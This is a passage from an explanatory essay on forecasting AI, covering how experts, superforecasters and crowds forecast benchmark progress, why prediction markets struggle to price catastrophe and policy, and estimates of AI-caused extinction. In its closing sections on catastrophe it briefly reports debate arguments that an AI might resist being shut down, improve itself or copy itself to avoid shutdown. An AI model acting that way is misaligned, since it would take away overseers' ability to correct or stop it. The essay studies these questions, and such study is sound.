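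The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even lower. They gave a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%, apparently because they had missed Minerva's result, which came out around the time these answers were due. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the group's final forecast was still too low.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters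 had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject. Because the AI and climate experts were different people, an institution that wants forecasts about AI still has some reason to ask AI experts, but less reason to assume that experts beat superforecasters in general.

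### A panel that forecasts every month

The XPT collected forecasts once, years before the outcomes were known. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people since June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

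For many questions about quantities, panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, which shows how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues calculated that this individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts for the other 51%, neither of which is visible when only a median is reported.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. *Introducing LEAP* compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. The public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts.

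The Forecasting Research Institute's clearest evidence of underestimation comes from the survey of November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

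This verdict rests on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the article, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The benchmark's problems also change over time. A lucky score on one small set can permanently raise the final answer to the 2026 question, because a lower score on a later set would not reduce it. The experts' forecasts were still clearly too low, but only by about three problems.

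A second test concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model has an 80% time horizon of three hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

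On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which doubled the record. This question doesn't resolve until the end of 2026, but the public's median was already too low. The experts' median will be right only if the record rises by just another 10% in the almost eight months that remained.

Some LEAP results are easy to misread as probabilities. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Commenters noticed that the survey had asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest to reality, and the institute corrected its wording. A panelist who was certain that most of the panel would choose other scenarios could still answer 23%. When the question resolves, it will test how well panelists predicted both AI progress and one another's opinions.

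### A year when the median was close

Some crowds' forecasts have not been too low. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
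|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
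| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. About a third of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, so they were very well calibrated.

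The result was better partly because these forecasts covered only the next year. The respondents were also unusual, since the AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who expect rapid progress are less likely to underestimate next year's test scores. The survey shows that a crowd can be well calibrated on benchmarks, but a panel of typical experts may not be.

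The overall median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly by luck, because it mixed early answers that were too low with later ones that were too high. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and its reported score raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

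Some forecasters overestimated progress on FrontierMath in 2025. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), the community's median was 65.7%, and the middle half of its forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. The actual score was 40.7%, well below that range. Only 15 people had forecast, but the result shows that Metaculus forecasts have been too high as well as too low. An analyst at Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also wrote in May that he expected a score clearly above 50%.

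The forecasters' stated reasons help explain the other errors. Some whose Cybench forecasts were too low hadn't extended the existing trend, while others assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Forecasters argued that companies were optimising their models for the test and that scores, once they start to improve, usually rise quickly to the maximum. These arguments were sensible, but progress slowed before scores reached the level they expected.

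The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year is over, but one individual's forecasts offer an early indication. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that the time-horizon forecast she made in mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought this prediction had failed too, then found the case more ambiguous. Her results suggest that the tendency to underestimate AI progress had not disappeared, though one person's results don't measure a crowd's accuracy.

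### Revenue, adoption and dangerous capabilities

In the survey for 2025, revenue was almost twice the median forecast, even though the respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone. This gives little support to the common view that AI improves quickly on tests but changes the world slowly, so that forecasters who underestimate benchmark results might overestimate practical effects.

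Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year.

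LEAP had a similar problem with one of its questions on adoption. Panelists saw an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030. The paper behind the estimate was later revised, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% as the baseline. The same 18% forecast therefore implies just over fourfold growth instead of ninefold. If panelists think in multiples of the current figure, an error in that figure carries over into the pooled forecast, and adding more panelists can't remove it.

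Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about AI, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Many probably picked a small round number without much thought. The question measures what worries Americans most, which may have little to do with how widely they use AI.

The survey also covered dangerous capabilities, using the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that all three happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to measure skill.

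The worst of these forecasts were on the biological question. Many respondents focused on whether AI could invent a new kind of threat, which they thought unlikely. A model could also reach the higher level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and they mistakenly thought this was unlikely too. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in an earlier study.

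OpenAI's levels describe what a model could help someone do, and the company decides when a model has reached them. Forecasters therefore had to predict both the technology and the company's judgement. OpenAI removed its category for persuasion during the year, so a fourth question did not resolve. The three that resolved suggest that people can underestimate dangerous capabilities, not just test scores, but they don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the resulting harm.

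The XPT's results on hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that forecasts of physical adoption are more likely to be too high. LEAP should eventually test this for AI. Its median expert expects autonomous vehicles to make 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster extends the existing growth rate and gets 2.2%. If he is right, experts will have overestimated the adoption of autonomous vehicles, even though they underestimated the progress of AI models.

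### Pooled forecasts against individuals and trend lines

Pooling improved accuracy in the XPT. On the resolved questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the pooled forecast ahead of about 84% of participants. By comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

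A median also protects against careless answers. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, about the highest average the tasks allow. Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit. These impossible answers had little effect on the median of 1.1.

Pooling cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. On the XPT's AI questions, most forecasts were too low, so the pooled forecast was too low as well. An institution that added a hundred more forecasters with the same expectations would get a less variable estimate, but it would still be too low.

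The institute also compared the forecasts of the 169 selected participants, who had debated for months, with two simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Their pooled median did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

That comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which suited simple rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For MATH, a rule that predicted no change would have been far off, and a trend line drawn in 2021 would have been based on few earlier scores and no information about Minerva.

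Extrapolating trends has a mixed record in forecasting AI more generally. Forecasters who relied on their sense that the Cybench tasks were hard would have done better by extending the trend. On revenue, respondents did extend the trend, but their forecasts were still far too low because growth sped up. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who extrapolate from graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The near-ties on ForecastBench and FutureEval in 2026 fit that expectation fairly well, although AI had not yet pulled ahead.

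Institutions can therefore check a panel's forecast against the trend. If the median expert expects progress to slow, an institution can ask why before relying on the forecast. LEAP's experts, for example, predict that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030, while the trend implies 6.8%. The panel expects growth to fall 4.8 percentage points short of the trend, whether because of AI or something else.

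### How many separate surprises there were

How strongly the four underestimates in the XPT suggest bias depends on how independent the questions were. Superforecasters gave none of the four results a probability above 20.1%. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would be this surprised by all four results about once in 600 tournaments. If all four results depended entirely on the same underlying advance, it would happen once in five. For experts, the same calculation gives about one in 28 for independent questions and more than two in five for fully dependent ones.

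The truth lies between these extremes, and probably not close to independence. All four tests measure language models, and progress in one often spreads to others. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and Steinhardt reports that that year's MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. The XPT also reused MATH and MMLU from Steinhardt's contest, so treating the two exercises as separate confirmations would count much of the same progress twice.

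Changes in longer-range forecasts are another sign of bias. A forecaster who makes full use of today's evidence should be as likely to revise an estimate up as down. But according to Sarma and colleagues, the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys held a year apart. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. These revisions were all in the same direction, but they may be reactions to the same few models, so they are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent revisions would be.

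The scores also do not show which forecasters to trust about the longer term. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than people who expected them later. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of the risk of human extinction.

An institution could respond to the record of underestimation by giving more weight to the upper part of the forecast range, which is more cautious than raising every benchmark forecast it receives. When LEAP's median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, a quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60%, and an institution that planned only for the median would have ignored them. Raising every forecast would have helped with the XPT's AI questions, LiveCodeBench Pro and Cybench, but it would have worsened the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and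 Metaculus users' forecast for FrontierMath. The institution would also have to guess how much to raise them, because the misses range from a few points to almost forty.

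## Why markets struggle to price catastrophe and policy choices

Most forecasts about AI catastrophe or the effects of a policy cannot be scored the way benchmark forecasts are. Attracting more traders would not solve this, because the problem is what the contracts pay, when they pay and what their prices mean.

### Bets nobody can collect

In a market on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2050, a Yes contract is worthless to its holder even if she is right, because she won't be alive to collect the $1. A No contract pays in every future in which anyone can spend money. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% would therefore pay as much for either side as someone who puts it at 1%, and the price of Yes falls towards zero whatever traders believe.

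Scoring rules have the same weakness. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt this quarter and is paid when the quarter ends. She does best by answering zero, because her answer affects her pay only if the firm survives.

One workaround is for a sceptic to pay a pessimist today and for the pessimist to pay back more later if the world survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% would take $100 now and promise up to $125 later, because she sees only an 80% chance of having to repay. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would want just over $101 back, so any repayment between those two amounts suits both. But the sceptic has to trust someone who thinks the world may end to keep money aside for decades. An exchange could demand collateral, but then the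 pessimist couldn't spend the money, which was her only reason to bet.

### Money tied up for years

Traders can collect on bets about a survivable disaster, but they still have to wait. Suppose the market gives a 10% chance of one within ten years, and a trader believes the chance is 1%. She can buy No for $0.90 and expects to get back $0.99. Her expected gain is 10% over ten years, or less than 1% a year, while a savings account at 4% would turn the same $0.90 into $1.33. So she doesn't trade, and the price stays where it is even though she thinks it is ten times too high.

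If a contract pays out in ten years and interest is 4%, a trader who is almost certain the event won't happen would not buy No until the Yes price passed 33 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 10% would buy Yes only below about 7 cents and No only once Yes cost more than 39 cents. Between those prices she has no reason to trade, so the price can sit almost anywhere in that range without anyone correcting it.

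The exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on the money in open bets. But a trader who expects to earn more elsewhere still gives up the difference, and people who expect rapid AI progress may also expect high returns on AI shares.

Conditional bets make the wait worse, because the exchange refunds them if the condition fails. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the play-money exchange Manifold, describes a contract at 50% that a trader thinks should be at 80%, with an even chance of a refund. It concludes that she would do better with a savings account at 4%. That is too strong, since the bet returns 30% on average and the account would take almost seven years to match it. But a 30-point error is huge, and if the price were only five points too low, the account would catch up in about 15 months.

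Extra trading may also help most in long markets. Asterisk (2026) compared markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in those lasting at least 90 days.

### Why a pause can look dangerous

As in the earlier example of an election and a weak economy, a conditional price can mix the effect of a policy with the reasons for adopting it. Suppose an AI developer privately learns whether its new model is highly dangerous, while traders know only that the chance is 30%. The developer pauses 90% of the time if the model is highly dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A pause halves the chance of a serious incident, from 40% to 20% if the model is highly dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it is not.

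The developer pauses in 34% of all cases, with danger high in 27% (0.3 × 0.9) and low in 7% (0.7 × 0.1). An incident follows a pause in 27% × 0.20 + 7% × 0.02 = 5.54% of all cases. Dividing 5.54% by 34% gives a price of 16.3% for an incident if the developer pauses, and the same calculation gives 5.6% if it does not.

| Chance of an incident | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional market price | 16.3% | 5.6% |
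| If the developer made this choice in every case | 7.4% | 14.8% |

Pausing halves the risk, but a board that read the prices as the effects of its options would think that pausing nearly triples it. The traders have made no mistake. Learning that a pause will happen raises the chance that danger is high from 30% to 79%, and the price reflects both this higher chance and the benefit of pausing.

The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes this problem for decision markets in general. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose instead asking people to suppose that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. That is the right question, but a market can't settle it because nobody will observe what happens both with and without the policy.

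### Letting the market decide

If the developer promised to follow the market, its private knowledge would no longer affect the choice. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that prices would still mislead. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund all bets on the other coin.

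Coin A is the better choice, but traders do better by betting on B. If they discover that B always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, they win. A Manifold user ran this as a real market in which everyone would learn the truth about B a day before the close, and the price of B soon rose to 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before the decision. He would let people with inside knowledge trade, and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand so that no new information can arrive in between. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a market at every possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

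This would work in the pause example if the developer's staff traded on what they knew. When danger was high, the price would move to 20% with a pause and 40% without one. When danger was low, it would move to 2% with a pause and 4% without one, so pausing would look safer in both cases. But the staff would need permission to trade on confidential test results and enough reason to do it.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can mislead even without outside information. Suppose a market is used to decide on a bailout when a crisis may be near. If traders believe that bailouts are approved only when the outlook is bad, they will treat approval as bad news and bid down its price, so a useful bailout can be rejected. Traders could easily treat an AI pause the same way. The essay concedes that the effect is weaker when traders already agree about the outlook.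 A separate market on the outlook might also help, because people with private information could bet on it directly.

Traders may also gain by steering the decision. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen. For example, option A may be priced at 80%, its true chance of success, while option B is priced at 30% but has a true chance of 75%. If the trader raises B's price to 75%, A wins and her trade is refunded. If she raises it to 81%, B wins despite being the worse option, and she expects to make about $42 with Hanson's market maker at b = 100.

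### Choosing at random

Choosing at random breaks the link between an action and the reasons for it. If a coin flip decided every pause, the prices in the example would be 7.4% and 14.8%, which are the true effects. But the developer would have to ignore its own judgement, so supporters of the idea would randomise only a small share of decisions.

Deciding a small share of cases by coin flip does very little if every bet on the chosen action stands, however that action was chosen. If coin flips decided 5% of cases, the market would price catastrophe at 15.7% with a pause and 6.0% without. Coin flips would have to decide almost 60% of cases before pausing looked safer.

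Settling bets only when the decision was made at random, and refunding the rest, works better. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a scheme for forecasting whether scientific findings will hold up. The organisers could repeat a random 5% of the studies and multiply those payoffs by 20 to make up for the markets that never pay. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that chance has to play a part because no scoring rule can guarantee that honest forecasts pay best if the option with the highest price is always chosen.

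Rare settlement makes manipulation cheap, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*. In its example, officials award a contract by coin flip 1% of the time and otherwise usually pick the bidder with the higher price. A bad contractor could stake about 160 times the contract's value on its own price and still profit on average, because it would rarely lose the stake. This calculation leaves out the replication scheme's larger payoffs. Those would multiply the manipulator's losses too, but every trader would then need enough money to cover a loss a hundred times larger.

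For AI risk, the coin flip itself is probably a bigger obstacle. A developer that believed its model was dangerous would sometimes have to carry on because of the flip, which few regulators would accept. The method suits low-stakes decisions that a company makes repeatedly, such as which safety test to run first.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even an accurate price can become wrong once people act on it. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance if nobody responds and a 3% chance if the developer adds safeguards, and the developer adds them whenever the price is above 10%. Any price above 10% then lowers the true chance to 3%, while any other price leaves it at 30%, so no price can match the true chance.

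A gradual response avoids the contradiction. If the chance of safeguards rises steadily from zero at a price of 0% to certainty at a price of 30%, a price of about 16% is correct. But the developer needs to know the risk with safeguards and the risk without them, and the 16% price gives neither. Two conditional markets could estimate those risks directly, but they would bring back the confounding.

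Successful warnings also make a forecaster's record look worse. If a forecaster gives each of ten possible incidents a 30% chance, and the warnings prompt effective action so that none occurs, the forecaster will look like an alarmist.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can bet on early warning signs instead of the catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a warning sign appearing by 2028, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 17% if it appears and 2% if it does not. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. A market can settle whether the sign appears, but the 17% and 2%, which connect the sign to the catastrophe, remain untested. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" and allow that the gains from better forecasting may be limited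 to the next one to five years.

Choice-matching, one of the methods Lehmann reviews, uses a near-term question to encourage honest answers about the long term. Each person picks an answer to the long-term question and then makes a forecast on the near-term one, which can be checked. Her pay depends partly on the accuracy of her own near-term forecast and partly on the accuracy of forecasts by others who picked the same long-term answer. If she thinks people who share her view of the distant future will forecast the near future best, she can expect to earn the most by picking the answer she believes.

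The method fails if people disagree about how the two questions are related. Researchers in a Warsaw study assumed that people who would pay more for solar panels would also give more to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought the two went together, and 25% thought the opposite. AI forecasters could easily split in the same way, since some might see a small disaster as a sign of worse to come, while others might expect it to prompt rules that prevent a larger one.

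### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to work hard on questions that may never resolve. Karger and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question properly, her best guess at that group's median is her own estimate of the truth.

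They first tested the method on ten short-run questions, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to compete for prizes for accuracy, compete for prizes for closeness to a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), or enter a prize draw. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the prize draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than accuracy prizes.

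Lehmann points out that these participants had more reason to aim at the truth because they were predicting known experts rather than people like themselves.

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecasts of total deaths were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The official counts were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

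Agreement between two careful groups is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Most forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and the method could have rewarded them for sharing that mistake.

It also discourages people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article does better to ignore it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with trade secrets, such as an unreleased model's test results.

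Forecasters could also all give the same low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues would guard against this by choosing people who care about their reputations and keeping team membership anonymous. In an anonymous survey after the COVID exercise, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

Peer prediction covers a wider range of methods that check people's answers against one another. For example, a journal editor can pay each reviewer according to how well her verdict predicts another reviewer's. A reviewer who liked the paper should expect others to like it more often than usual, so honesty pays if the others are honest. But the reviewers would earn at least as much if they all rejected every paper. In one experiment Lehmann describes, online workers soon settled on false answers that paid more, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

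In the Bayesian truth serum, a method from 2004, people give both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. In most studies of it, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the method. Participants' answers did become more accurate, but this is evidence for the effect of that reassurance rather than of the method, and the reassurance may not be true.

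Self-resolving markets pay according to their own closing price. In one experiment, these markets matched ordinary markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a comprehension test on the rules. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets reward honesty only if traders start from the same beliefs, and people who argue about AI risk plainly do not. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and does not yet recommend any for use in policy or business.

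### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Financial markets may already contain a forecast about AI without a special contract. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people will save less today if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings, which raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). This signal avoids the payout problem because pessimists can act on their beliefs by spending now.

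In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the growth of their consumption and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% instead, it would be 11%.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023. In *AGI and the EMH*, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Investors sure of the second explanation could try to profit by borrowing, as commenters on the post discussed. But lenders limit how much one person can borrow, and a bet that rates will rise pays off only if other investors change their minds in time.

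Other critics doubt the link between AI and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. For instance, if AI leads to new products that people can buy only later, they might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction may also keep saving for the futures in which they survive.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In the model, households control more AI labour if they hold more wealth when transformative AI arrives, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. One-year rates reach 10 to 16%, against about 3% without that competition. A high rate could therefore reflect hopes of growth, fear of extinction or competition for wealth, and a safety regulator would need to know which.

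Interest rates are also a poor measure of moderate risks. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, so it would raise a 3% rate to only about 3.35%. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation expectations could easily hide that increase. Low rates are some evidence against a near-certain transformation soon, but they can't distinguish a 10% risk of extinction from a 1% risk.

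## Expert and superforecaster estimates of AI catastrophe

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe mostly come from asking people directly, because nobody can collect on a bet about human extinction. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament whose short-run forecasts of AI progress proved too low, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts also forecast how much harm AI would do by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

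| Median forecast of harm caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction from AI is eight times as high. Some well-known individual estimates are higher still. Scott Alexander recalls in *The extinction tournament* that he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

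Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Alexander suggests this may be because AI could hunt down survivors.

Superforecasters and experts still each gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks. They may have thought that AI risk was underfunded relative to its size, even if they thought the risk was small.

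For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who scored in the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting other people's answers goes with skill at predicting the distant future. If it does, the superforecasters' advantage would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

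### Months of argument

In the XPT's team debates, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, might resist being shut down, and would need to succeed only once.

The tournament's report concluded that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they came with because so little evidence bears on the question (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

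Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

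The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and estimates of various long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gives an institution little basis for choosing which of those estimates to trust. Only some of the resolved questions were about AI, so the test could have missed a forecasting skill specific to AI.

Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will help show which group was right about the speed of progress, but people who agree that AGI exists can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

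### The questions that divide the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive debate that the institute ran in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The two groups therefore differed in background as well as opinion, and neither was a random sample.

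Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

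Participants had to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

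Resolving even a good crux may not narrow a disagreement. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives evaluators a 60% chance of finding these abilities. She would raise her estimate to 24% if they did and lower it to 14% if they didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.3% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. If evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 14. If they find the abilities, both estimates rise and the gap grows to almost 24 points.

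The institute estimated that resolving one of its top cruxes would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes. Scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are therefore of limited use for judging catastrophic risk, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about them and still see little reason to change her estimate of the risk.

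The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% and 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

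Much of the remaining disagreement came from the two sides' starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

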